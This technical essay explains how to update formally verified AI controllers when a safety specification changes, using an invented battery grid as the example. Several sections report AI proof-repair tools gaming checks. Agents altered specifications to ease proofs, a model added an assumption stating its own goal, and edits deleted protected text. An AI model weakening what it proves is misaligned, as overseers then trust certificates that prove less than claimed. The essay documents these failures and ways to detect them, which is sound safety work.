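A package of changes follows the strictest rule that applies to any part of it. Permanent loosening and permanent tightening both need at least seven votes, so the rules for them differ mostly in speed and evidence. The rules have to impose a delay on loosening, because the controller's old certificate remains valid under looser terms and the operator could otherwise start using them on the day of the vote. During the delay, residents can object and engineers can look for dangers that the delegates missed.

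The list should also have legal force. If a change isn't on it, the old wording should continue to apply, even if all nine delegates voted for the new document. Drafters would then have a strong reason to make the list complete.

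## Finding out which proofs survive a change

Under the procedure for the invented grid, a tighter limit takes effect once a controller has a certificate for it. If the verifier needs three weeks to produce the certificate, the old limit stays in force for those three weeks unless the safety officer imposes a temporary limit. The engineers therefore need to know how much of the old certificate they can keep.

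### What follows from logic alone

Let $B$ be everything the controller might do in the world model. Its certificate proves that $B$ lies within $P(S)$, the behaviours that the specification $S$ permits. If the delegates loosen $S$ to $S'$, then

$$B \subseteq P(S) \subseteq P(S')$$

and the old proof is also a proof of the new specification. After a tightening, $P(S')$ is smaller than $P(S)$, so the second step fails. The controller may still comply, but nobody has shown that it does.

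A proof can survive a stricter limit if it established a lower risk than the old limit required. The parties agreed on an outage limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, but the grid controller's certificate proves that the risk is at most 0.4 in 1,000. If they lower the limit to 0.5 in 1,000, the certificate already covers it. If they lower it to 0.2, the engineers have to do new work. The controller may still meet that limit, because its true outage risk could be 0.1 in 1,000 and the proof too coarse to show it.

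Engineers should record the strongest result they have proved. If they record only "passes at 1 in 1,000", they will have to run the verifier again to find out whether the system passes at 0.5 in 1,000.

Slack also helps with mixed changes. If the delegates pass the package that sets an outage limit of 0.5 in 1,000 and a temperature limit of 47 °C, the old certificate has enough slack to cover the new outage limit, and it covers the new temperature limit because that limit is looser than the old one. The same controller can keep running without a new proof.

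A new world model can invalidate any proof unless it allows only cases that the old model also allowed. For example, if the old model let demand rise by up to 30% in an hour, and the new one allows only 20% but is otherwise the same, a proof that covered every case in the old model also covers every case in the new one.

Slack gives much less protection against other changes to the model. If the correction shifts the probability of any event on a given day by at most $\varepsilon$, the yearly outage probability shifts by at most $365\varepsilon$. The certified bound is 0.6 in 1,000 below the agreed limit, so the certificate is sure to survive only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.6 in a million. Few corrections will be that small, so the engineers will usually have to check what the correction affects.

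### Tracing a change through the proofs

A large certificate consists of many smaller results, and most changes affect only some of them. The grid's proofs might depend on each other like this:

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Cells stay below 45 °C | Battery model, charging rules |
| Batteries can supply four hours of peak demand | Battery model, charging rules, demand forecast |
| Long outages have a probability of at most 0.4 in 1,000 | The supply result, weather model |

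A new weather model affects only the outage bound. A new demand forecast affects the supply result and, through it, the outage bound. A new battery model affects all three.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, use this kind of change-impact analysis when designing AI chips together with their software. They keep a graph of definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs. After a change, their checker keeps the unaffected items and checks only the changed ones and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly, taking premises before conclusions.

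Rechecking only the affected items is provably sound if the dependency graph has no cycles and records every dependency, and if the checker tests all affected items against their new statements and accepts a result only after accepting its premises. Every result that the checker keeps or newly accepts then follows from the revised assumptions.

Complete records are the hardest condition to meet. The outage proof might assume that batteries never shut down because of heat. If nobody recorded this assumption, a new battery model could make it false while the weather and supply results still looked fine. Having the proof checker record which premises each proof uses is safer than having engineers list them from memory. A full recheck whenever the certificate expires would also catch missing links.

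The savings depend on how well a change fits the graph. In one test, Ding and Shang refined a design in five steps and checked it after each. By the fifth step, reusing earlier proofs had cut the checker's queries from 92 to 27 and made it 2.51 times as fast. But when an AI agent edited a real program seven times, the edits invalidated one large item that contained much of the proof. Reusing whole items cut checking time by less than 2%, and also reusing identical queries inside them made checking only 1.25 times as fast. Engineers who expect amendments should split their proofs into small pieces.

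The engineers can also complete the proofs for some amendments in advance. Ding and Shang prove a template once for a whole family of designs, and checking each design then takes about 25 milliseconds. The grid's technical committee can set the temperature limit anywhere from 43 to 46 °C. If the engineers prove that a controller set to any limit in that range stays within that limit and meets the outage bound, the committee can change the limit without waiting for a new proof.

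ARIA wants to build this sort of checking into databases. In the programme thesis, Ammann describes "proof-aware writes", where the database can refuse a change that doesn't come with a valid proof. Adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything, and certificates would be stored beside the world models they rely on. The database would also merge separate drafts and identify any constraint that the combination violates. This would be useful if the owners drafted a lower temperature limit while the city drafted a stricter outage limit, because each draft might have a certified controller even if no controller could meet both. These are ARIA's aims, and the thesis reports no results yet.

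### Reusing the search through a neural network

A dependency graph helps less when the controller is a neural network, because the proof may be one enormous search. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse parts of that search.

The method applies to networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron is either active, passing on a positive input unchanged, or inactive, turning a negative input into zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check.

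Suppose engineers have combined the controller and the battery model into one such network. Its inputs are sensor readings, and its output is the peak temperature of the cells. The verifier takes a region of possible inputs, $X$, and a set of forbidden outputs, $Y$, here all temperatures above 45 °C. It searches $X$ for an input that produces an output in $Y$. If none exists, the controller is safe in this model.

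Branch-and-bound verifiers first calculate a rough range that contains every possible output. If the range stays below 45 °C, the proof is complete. Otherwise they pick a neuron, split the problem into the case where it is active and the case where it is inactive, and calculate a tighter range for each. They keep splitting until they have ruled out a violation in every case or found a real one. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron, but the verifier can often rule out a whole branch early.

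Suppose the verifier finds that no input can lead to a forbidden output while neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active. Elsaleh and colleagues record this combination as a conflict. When the verifier assumes in a later search that neuron 1 is inactive, it can conclude that neuron 2 must also be inactive in any violation, and skip the branch where neuron 2 is active. A separate program, a SAT solver, keeps track of the conflicts and works out what they imply.

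A new query can inherit the conflicts of an old one if both concern the same network and

$$X_{\text{new}} \subseteq X_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_{\text{new}} \subseteq Y_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose an inherited conflict were wrong, so that some input in the new region produced both the ruled-out combination of neuron states and a newly forbidden output. That input would also lie in the old region, and its output in the old forbidden set. Since the network is the same, the neurons would be in the same states, so the old search would have been wrong to rule out the combination.

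Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier. In one test, they looked for the largest disturbance an image classifier could tolerate without changing its answer. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds (a 1.35× speed-up). Another test used 491 queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system. The verifier split the input region whenever it timed out, and each part inherited the conflicts found so far. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds (a 1.92× speed-up).

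### Why tightening is the hard case

A tightened specification forbids more outputs, so it fails the condition for inheriting conflicts. If the delegates lower the limit from 45 to 43 °C, temperatures between the two become forbidden. An input that leaves neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active might lead to 44 °C. The old search correctly ruled out that combination, but a new search that inherited the conflict could skip a real violation and certify an unsafe controller.

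Loosening the limit does meet the condition, but then a certified controller doesn't need another search, because its certificate already covers the looser limit. The same is true if the parties narrow the range of conditions in which the controller may operate. Inherited conflicts save work only when the earlier search found a violation or ran out of time, as in both tests above.

Conflicts from earlier searches could still help the delegates before a vote, for example if they want to know the strictest limit that the present controller can meet. The engineers could try 41 °C first. If the controller fails, they can reuse the conflicts from that search when they try 43 °C, because any temperature above 43 °C is also above 41 °C. If it passes at 43 °C, they can try 42 °C with the conflicts from 41 °C, but not with those from 43 °C. Engineers can therefore reuse more conflicts if they start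 with a strict limit and work towards looser ones.

Engineers could also reuse more of the old search by storing a number for each branch, such as its maximum temperature. Suppose the old proof ended in four branches, with maximum temperatures of 41.2, 42.6, 43.9 and 44.8 °C. If the limit falls to 43 °C, the first two results still hold, and the verifier has to recheck only the other two. This uses slack in the same way as with the outage bound, but separately for each branch.

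### When the network itself changes

If the controller can't meet the new limit, engineers may have to retrain it. They may also change it for reasons unrelated to the specification, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits to make it run faster. Either change alters the network, so old conflicts are no longer reliable.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the way the old proof divided the problem into cases, but not the result for each case. IVAN removes splits that helped little, checks every remaining case against the new network, and splits further where necessary. This is sound because the cases cover every possibility for any network with the same arrangement of neurons. For the same reason, it should also be sound if the specification is tightened, though Ugare and colleagues tested it only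 on changed networks.

On image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again, and on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions it was 3.8 times as fast. Most of those networks had changed only by having their weights rounded. When the researchers instead changed every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN still helped on all five networks tested. At 10%, it slowed the verifier down on four, because the old cases no longer suited the new network. IVAN might therefore speed up verification after a light adjustment of the grid's controller, but probably not after heavy retraining.

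For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues calculate how much the old tree can tolerate. If the property concerns a single output, such as a temperature, the tree still proves it as long as

$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\eta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights), $m$ is the smallest margin in the old proof, and $\eta$ is the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer. With a margin of 1.2 °C and a signal of at most 40, the tree tolerates a change of 0.03. With half the margin it would tolerate only 0.015, so a controller that barely passes is harder to update.

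Olive, a later tool presented in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the old proof to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a violation, and checks those first. In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive was often much faster than IVAN when the new network violated the property, and on one problem it was over 400 times as fast. When the property still held, the two tools took about the same time because both had to check every case. Engineers could use a tool like this to reject bad retrained controllers quickly, but it won't speed up the certification of good ones.

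Another approach is to compare the two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* studies how to prove that a pruned and retrained network is equivalent to the validated one. For the grid, proving near-equivalence could be enough. If the new controller's peak temperatures were never more than 0.5 °C above the old one's, a certificate with 1.2 °C to spare would also hold for the new controller. The comparison would have to cover a whole period of operation, because small differences in each charging decision can add up.

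### When reuse costs more than it saves

Looking for reusable results also takes time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that stores templates. A template is a set of ranges for the values at one layer of the network, together with a proof that any values within those ranges lead to a safe output. If a new query's values at that layer fall within those ranges, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

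A network has $L$ layers, the template sits after layer $k$, and a share $\rho$ of the queries match it. If making and comparing templates adds a fraction $c$ to the original checking time, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}}$$

With seven layers, a template after the third and $c$ at 5%, templates make the verifier 1.31 times as fast if half of the queries match. If fewer than about 9% match, they slow it down.

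Das and colleagues found that a standard way of placing templates made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. The difference depends partly on how many neurons stay either active or inactive throughout each query. If different queries leave different neurons undecided, a template that covers all the queries has to allow for every one of those neurons, and its ranges become too wide to prove anything. Networks trained to be easy to certify usually matched templates more often.

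The researchers' own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries and turns templates off if they seem unlikely to help. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the standard placement. The tests used image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to a battery controller, but sampling first is sensible for any kind of reuse. The grid's engineers should also measure how long recertification takes before they promise the delegates a date. If two controllers perform equally well, the parties have a good reason to choose the one easier to recertify.

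### Updating a bound on probability

The grid's outage limit concerns a probability, so the grid's world model may be a Markov decision process. This kind of model consists of states (such as "normal" and "fault"), the choices available in each state, and the probability that each choice leads to each next state.

In 2011, Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and Hongyang Qu published an incremental method for these models. It divides the states into groups whose members can all reach one another, then calculates results for each group in order, starting with the groups that lead to no others. If a probability changes, it recalculates only the group containing the change and the groups that can lead to it. In 2012, they and two colleagues extended the idea to systems that change while running, including updates to the model itself. Neither method saves much computation if most states can reach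 one another, as they might on a grid that returns to normal after every fault.

Engineers can often avoid recalculating by storing the bound in a form that is easy to check. For a fixed controller, they give each state $s$ a number $v(s)$ that is never negative and is 1 for a long outage. If every other state satisfies

$$v(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,v(s')$$

for every choice open to the surroundings, then $v(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of a long outage starting from $s$. Each inequality involves only the probabilities of leaving one state. If the parties correct those probabilities for one state, the engineers have to recheck only that state's inequality.

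In a simplified model, the grid has a 2% chance of one serious fault a year, and the engineers have stored $v(\text{fault}) = 0.02$ as an upper bound on the chance that a fault turns into a long outage. The bound for the year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4 in 1,000. If new data raise their best estimate of that chance from 1.8% to 1.9%, the stored 2% still covers it, and this one comparison shows that the whole certificate still holds. If the data raise the estimate to 2.5%, the engineers have to increase $v(\text{fault})$ to 0.025, which raises the yearly bound to 0.5 in 1,000, still within the agreed limit of 1 in 1,000. The correction spreads backwards through the model until it reaches a state with a stored value already high enough to cover it.

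ARIA's thesis lists functions of this kind among the certificates its software should support. When a system is too complex for anyone to write the function by hand, Ammann proposes training a neural network to find it. After a change, the old function is an obvious starting point for finding a new one.

### Choosing what to redo

The engineers should start with the option that takes the least work and move on only if it fails. They need to distinguish a failed proof from a failed controller. If the verifier runs out of time or its estimates are too rough to settle the question, they have reason to improve the analysis or repair the proof. Retraining the controller makes sense if the verifier has found a real violation in the world model, or if better analysis keeps failing and a new controller would be easier to certify. Adding a shield, which overrides unsafe actions as the system runs,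 may be quicker than either.

| Decision | When it applies | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the certificate | The change is a loosening, or the proved bound already meets the new limit | The outage limit falls from 1 to 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Recheck part of it | The dependency records are complete and the change affects only some of the results | A new weather model affects the outage bound but not the temperature proof |
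| Re-prove everything | The change affects an assumption that most results share, the dependency records are unreliable, or the controller has a new arrangement of neurons | Engineers replace the battery model |
| Retrain the policy, then certify it | The verifier finds a real violation of the new terms | The delegates lower the limit to 40 °C, and the controller sometimes heats cells to 43 °C |

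## Repairing proofs without altering what they prove

Suppose the delegates on the invented grid lower the temperature limit to 43 °C. The controller already keeps the batteries cool enough, but its old proof fails because one step works only for 45 °C. An engineer asks an AI tool to repair the proof, and the proof checker accepts the result. The tool may have found a better argument, or it may have added an assumption that the air never gets warmer than 25 °C, which makes the theorem easier to prove but useless in a hot summer.

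Engineers write proofs like this in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A small checker at its core tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. As with a mistranslated specification, the checker can't detect that the statement in the file differs from the one the parties agreed on, so it will accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem.

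### What repairs used to cost

The best-known example of long-term proof maintenance is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). When the developers added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, re-verification took about a person-year. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke facts that proofs throughout the system relied on. By contrast, a new system call that combined existing ones took less than a person-week of proof work. On the grid, a new term on fires could likewise take a lot of proof work if engineers have to prove that each charging rule can't start a fire.

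The seL4 proofs also kept growing. Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that seL4 has no single proof, because different hardware and features need different ones. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that effort on seL4 rose in proportion to the size of a proof, and that the size of a proof rose with the square of the size of its statement. If the same held on the grid, a term twice as long would take about four times as much work to prove, which is a good reason to keep terms short.

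Before language models, repair tools handled only narrow kinds of change. Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020) presented one such tool, Pumpkin Pi, in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*. The tool takes a proof about an old data type and replaces each component with its counterpart in the new type. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method and illustrates it with a switch from unary numbers, which count up from zero one step at a time, to binary ones. This works because the two types are equivalent. The method could help if the grid's engineers changed how the model stores temperatures, but it couldn't repair a proof after a change between a 43 °C limit and a 45 °C limit, because those limits aren't equivalent.

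### What repairs cost now

AI agents have greatly reduced the work of routine repairs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The project took 102 days. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, any edit to the source code can break many of them. The two researchers moved the proofs 26 times to a new version of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change as well.

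They also updated their model of the hardware three times, which is the closest equivalent to correcting the grid's world model. These updates took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours. None of this is directly comparable with seL4's person-year, because reply capabilities were a more fundamental change. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have wanted to fix every proof after every edit.

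The agents needed supervision. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put them in separate files, which made it clear what the agents could edit. Near the end, they found that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. A design document mentioned the problem, but neither researcher had read all of it because it was so long.

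Proofs can also break when a program's behaviour hasn't changed. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small programs in 458 ways that Lean could prove equivalent to the originals, then rechecked the old proofs without editing them. When a rewrite moved some or all of a program into a separate function, only 4% of the human-written proofs survived on average, compared with 13% to 27% of those from three specialised AI models. Most of the failures were minor, though. Adding the new function's name to one step of the proof repaired 109 of the 139 cases where engineers on a real project might have tried that fix. A proof that fails after a contractor tidies the grid controller's code may therefore need only a small edit.

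### Repairs that change the question

When proofs are easier to repair, developers repair them more often, and each repair could alter the statement being proved. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) calls a repair a "false success" if the proof assistant accepts it even though it changed something the repair tool had no authority to change. In the CAPRI system, a repair must pass a second test as well as the proof assistant's check. Before the repair, the developer writes a "contract" that lists which text the tool may edit. A separate program then compares the old and new files and rejects the repair if any character outside that text has changed.

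The researchers tried five workflows on 12 failed Isabelle proofs from their own projects, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They ran each workflow three times on each proof and got 138 valid repairs in 180 runs.

| What the tool could do | Valid repairs, out of 36 | Accepted by Isabelle, but protected text altered |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the whole file, one attempt, no error message | 22 | 0 |
| Edit the whole file, one attempt, with the error message | 24 | 0 |
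| Edit the whole file, four attempts, error message from the start | 31 | 3 |
| Edit the whole file, four attempts, error messages only after its own failures | 32 | 3 |
| Edit only the proof, four attempts, error message from the start | 29 | 0 |

Six of the 144 final candidates that Isabelle accepted contained changes to protected text. In one, the tool had added an assumption that stated what it was supposed to prove. In the other five, it had deleted text next to the proof. All six came from workflows that let the tool edit the whole file and retry after a failure.

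Restricting the tool to the proof prevented this but lost two valid repairs out of 36. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a safety certificate, although 12 proofs are too few to measure either effect precisely. A failed repair is much less dangerous than a false success, because the engineers know they still have no proof.

### How small edits add up

A reviewer might spot one added assumption, but a task can also change gradually over dozens of edits. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, call this theory drift. Their example is a controller for two connected water tanks that had to satisfy four requirements: the tanks never overflow, the water reaches its target level in time, it stays there, and the system works acceptably for enough of the time.

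The project started with nine files and ten unfinished proofs. With ChatGPT's help, it grew to 16 files that Isabelle accepted without gaps. The researchers then compared the result with the original outline and found that 16 of its 100 definitions and statements had changed in substance. Some changes were necessary, such as giving meaning to terms the outline had left undefined. Others weakened the safety claim. For example, a completely full tank was unsafe under the outline but safe under the new version.

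The most serious change was to the main theorem. Let $A$ be the assumptions in the outline and $R_1$ to $R_4$ the four requirements. The researchers had intended to prove

$$A \Rightarrow R_1 \land R_2 \land R_3 \land R_4$$

but they ended up with

$$A \land R_2 \land R_3 \land R_4 \Rightarrow R_1 \land R_2 \land R_3 \land R_4$$

The second theorem is true, but it assumes three of its four conclusions, so only the claim about overflowing still needed a proof. The theorem's name still implied that the controller met all the requirements, which would have misled someone who read only the name.

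Woodcock and colleagues returned to the original nine files and redid the ten proofs under CAPRI contracts, reusing mathematics from the larger version. The new theorem no longer assumes any of the requirements directly, but it does assume that the tanks' behaviour fits a formal description, which includes a strict safety condition. Nobody has yet proved that the controller always produces such behaviour, and the researchers recorded this proof as a separate unfinished task. The delegates on the grid would need to see a task like that before accepting a certificate, because much of the safety claim depends on it.

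### When an assumption has to change

A repair sometimes should change an assumption, because the assumption has stopped being true. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes repairing a proof about a garbage collector, which is software that reclaims memory a program no longer needs. The original proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to newer ones. This was true as long as programs couldn't modify objects, but an extension to the collector allowed them to. Keeping the assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem wouldn't have covered the programs the extension was meant to support.

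OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposed replacing the old assumption with one that lets an older object point to a newer one if the collector has recorded the pointer. Wang decided that this matched what the collector was supposed to do. The repair took 59.3 hours of agent time and 415 human prompts. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026, but two days later an audit found the old assumption still in the conditions that connected the theorem to the actual program, where it had been since before the AI work began.

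The grid's proofs could go out of date in a similar way, for example if they assume that every cell is less than five years old. A tool allowed to edit only proofs would leave that assumption in place. Wang let Codex add and change supporting results but required a discussion before it changed a definition. The grid agreement should likewise let the delegates decide on assumptions.

### Keeping reviews up to date

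If the delegates do approve a new definition, it can change the meaning of terms whose wording stays the same. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, present a tool for Lean that finds the human reviews such a change affects. When a reviewer judges a statement, ProofPatch stores a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the content does. It computes the fingerprint after Lean has expanded all notation and filled in everything the author left implicit, so a change of notation or layout makes no difference. For a statement or definition $d$, the full fingerprint is

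$$R(d) = H\big(F(d), \{(u, R(u)) : u \in D(d)\}\big)$$

Here $F(d)$ is the fingerprint of $d$ alone, $D(d)$ is the set of project definitions that $d$ uses directly, and the function $H$ combines its inputs into one code. Each $R(u)$ also covers whatever $u$ uses, so a change anywhere in the chain changes $R(d)$. Reviewers can also lock a statement or definition. A program called the gate checks every proposed edit for broken locks and outdated reviews.

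In the researchers' example, a function called "clamp" moves a number into an interval, and "score" clamps a number to the range 0 to 100. Two reviewers have made seven decisions about six theorems. Someone then changes the definition of clamp from $\max(lo, \min(hi, x))$ to $\min(hi, \max(lo, x))$.

| Theorem | Reviews | Does it use clamp? | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clamped number never exceeds the upper limit | 1 | Yes | Review again |
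| A clamped number is never below the lower limit | 1 | Yes | Review again |
| Clamping doesn't change a number already in the interval | 1 | Yes | Review again |
| A score is never negative | 2 | Through score | Review again |
| A score never exceeds 100 | 1 | Through score | Review again |
| $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ | 1 | No | Keep |

The two definitions agree unless the lower limit is above the upper one. With a lower limit of 5, an upper limit of 0 and an input of 7, the old definition gives 5 and the new one gives 0. Every proof still passes, and an ordinary comparison of the files shows one changed line. ProofPatch sends back six of the seven reviews, including three on theorems that never mention clamp. It also blocks the edit because a reviewer had locked the definition.

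The reviewers then find that all six decisions still stand, since the theorems don't cover the impossible intervals. But the change could matter on the grid if a fault set a battery's minimum charging rate above its maximum. The charging rate would then exceed the maximum under the old definition but not under the new one.

Che and colleagues also tested the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to files in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. They made up a review for each of the 12,898 theorems, and ProofPatch sent back 118 of them. Comparing only the text of each statement would have missed 78 of those. A more careful text comparison missed one, but it sent back 1,831 reviews. ProofPatch missed none, but the researchers used the tool's own definition of a change as the standard. In 26 of the 118 cases, the theorem still stated the same fact as before.

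In a further test, an AI agent worked on Lean files in 344 runs, and no change to a locked statement got past the gate. In 200 of those runs, the researchers had altered a statement, usually to make it false, then locked it and asked the agent for a proof. The agent mostly gave up or returned files with errors. It produced only 13 files that the gate refused, and some of these simply left a proof unfinished. The result is encouraging, but the agent was fairly weak, repairing at most 7 of 31 broken proofs in Mathlib files, and a stronger agent would test the gate harder.

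### From the vote to the new certificate

After the delegates vote for 43 °C, the engineers should write the new formal statement, and a reviewer from each party should approve it before any repair begins. The engineers then lock the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. The AI tool may only edit the proofs and add supporting results. If it needs a different definition or assumption, the request goes to the delegates as a proposed amendment.

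When the tool returns a proof, the engineers run the proof assistant on the whole project, check that the locked parts are unchanged, and list every assumption behind the final theorem. If the change affects an earlier review, the party that did the review repeats it. For example, if the delegates have also changed the definition of a long outage, the city's reviewer checks the outage limit again, even though its wording is the same. Each party should run the checks on its own computers. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally verified their contract checker, and whoever controls the locks could also change them without permission.

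Reviewers still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the delegates voted for. ProofPatch can help by searching for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions that a proof doesn't need. On 1,527 statements that people had already judged, 88% to 96% of its warnings were correct, depending on how broadly the researchers counted a warning. But it found only 5% to 8% of the faulty statements. Most of the faulty statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. If the delegates meant that no cell may exceed 43 °C, but the formal statement limits the average temperature of each battery, a reviewer has to notice the difference.

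## Switching a running system to the new specification

Switching from one controller to another can cause harm even if each has a valid proof. Suppose the delegates on the invented grid lower the battery temperature limit from 45 to 40 °C because of the fire risk, and the engineers certify a new controller. At the moment of the switch, one battery is at 44 °C, which the old limit allowed. The new controller's certificate covers only batteries that start at or below 40 °C, so nobody has shown what it will do with this one. It might disconnect every hot battery at once and cut power to a district.

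A battery at 44 °C that can cool by at most 0.5 °C a minute needs at least eight minutes to meet a new limit of 40 °C, so the parties have to agree on which requirements apply in the meantime.

A switch can also go wrong if the new controller has no record of what the old one did. If the old controller has used 10 of the year's 12 permitted power interruptions by September and the new one starts counting from zero, the year's total could reach 22, even though each controller stayed within its limit.

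### Agreeing on rules for the gap

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, change a drone's mission while it is flying. They build on an earlier method called dynamic controller update, in which a program constructs a controller that handles both the handover and the new mission. The program needs the old and new specifications, a model of the surroundings, and a transition requirement, which is a rule for the handover itself. An update is correct if it meets four conditions:

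| Condition | On the grid |
|---|---|
| The old specification holds until the controller signals that it has stopped | Batteries stay at or below 45 °C until then |
| The new specification holds once the controller signals that it has started | Batteries stay at or below 40 °C from then on |
| The transition requirement holds throughout | For example, no battery above 40 °C may get warmer |
| After the swap, the old specification eventually stops, any new software or equipment comes into use, and the new specification starts | The controller can't keep the old limit forever |

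The new controller must also never get stuck or rely on preventing events it can't control, such as a heatwave. Finally, the program must map every state the old controller could be in to a suitable starting state for the new one. On the grid, this mapping would carry over the ten interruptions already used.

The mapping has to cover every state because the system keeps running while the program works. In one of the researchers' examples, a delivery drone gets new destinations in mid-flight. If the swap comes while the drone is carrying two packages, it keeps them on board at the next stop because they now belong somewhere else. If the new mission also forbids carrying three packages at once, the drone delivers the two packages under the old rules before switching.

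The standard transition requirement is that at least one of the two specifications always applies. This works for the hot battery, since the old limit can stay in force until the battery has cooled. But the only time limit in the fourth condition is "eventually", so the controller could take a month, and the parties should add a deadline.

The standard requirement fails if the two specifications contradict each other. Zudaire and colleagues describe a drone that has to stay out of the right-hand side of an area until a new mission closes the left-hand side instead. Wherever the drone is at the switch, it breaks one of the two rules. They solve this by allowing a short period in which neither rule applies but the drone must stay in two squares at the bottom of the map. The grid would have the same problem if the old terms required batteries to be at least 60% charged, to provide backup, and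 the new terms allowed at most 50%, to reduce the fire risk, because a battery at 55% would break both rules.

Without a rule for the gap between the old and new specifications, the controller could do anything before the new one started. Even with rules, it can do things nobody asked for. In one simulated flight, Zudaire and colleagues' controller made the drone spin round during the handover because no requirement ruled it out.

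The parties may also disagree about the transition requirement. Suppose 100 batteries are at 44 °C and can't supply power while they cool. Cooling them all at once leaves the city without backup for eight minutes. Cooling ten at a time keeps 90% of the backup available but takes 80 minutes, and the last ten stay hot for the first 72. The city will probably prefer the second plan and the owners the first, so the delegates should vote on the transition requirement together with the new limit.

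Zudaire and colleagues tested four mission changes, some on a real quadcopter and some in simulation. The program took between 2 and 37 seconds to produce each update. Each test used a single drone with a fairly simple model, and producing an update for a grid with thousands of batteries could take much longer.

### Finishing what the old controller started

A specification can also create duties that take time to finish. Zudaire and colleagues' method drops the old mission's unfinished duties at the handover unless the transition requirement preserves them. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) preserves them automatically. In its main example, a satellite collects measurements from stations on Mars and sends each station instructions. One station breaks down, so the satellite needs a new controller that doesn't wait for it. But another station may already have sent a measurement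 and be waiting for a reply, which a controller built only from the new specification might never send.

One method carries over any duty that the old specification had already created and that the system can complete in finite time. Standing rules, such as a permanent temperature limit, end with the old version. A monitor tracks which duties remain at each moment. The worst-case computational complexity of building a controller this way is no higher than that of building one that starts with nothing carried over.

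Finkbeiner and colleagues tried the method on 21 pairs of old and new specifications. For 17 pairs, the system could switch at any time. For the other four, it could switch only when certain duties were outstanding, and in one case from just three of the monitor's nine states. Some of the failures involved a program that shares a resource among several users. The old specification still required giving a user access, while the new one forbade access that nobody had requested.

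The grid could face a similar conflict. Suppose the old controller already has a duty to fill a hospital's battery by 6 p.m., and the limit drops to 40 °C at 5 p.m. If charging in time would heat the battery to 43 °C, no controller can meet both demands. The parties could delay the switch by an hour, or drop the duty and send the hospital a generator. The generator is the better choice if the new limit is meant to prevent a fire. The amendment should therefore list which existing duties remain in force after the switch.

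### Preparing shields for many specifications

A shield is often quicker to change than a controller because it only has to block unsafe actions, but shields normally enforce one fixed specification. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare for a family of specifications by designing one shield in advance for each restriction that might apply. When several restrictions apply at once, their program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow, then removes any action that could lead to a state with no allowed actions left.

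The second step is necessary because shields that each work alone can conflict when combined. In some state, one shield might allow a battery only to discharge while another allows it only to rest. The combined shield has to keep the battery from reaching that state.

If 20 restrictions could each be on or off, the engineers would need 20 shields instead of about a million, one for each combination. Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely they divided up the space. Adapting the shield at each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, and computing a new one from scratch took up to five times as long. The simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real one might have to slow down and wait for its shield. Batteries whose temperature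 changes by half a degree a minute would leave plenty of time to adapt the shield.

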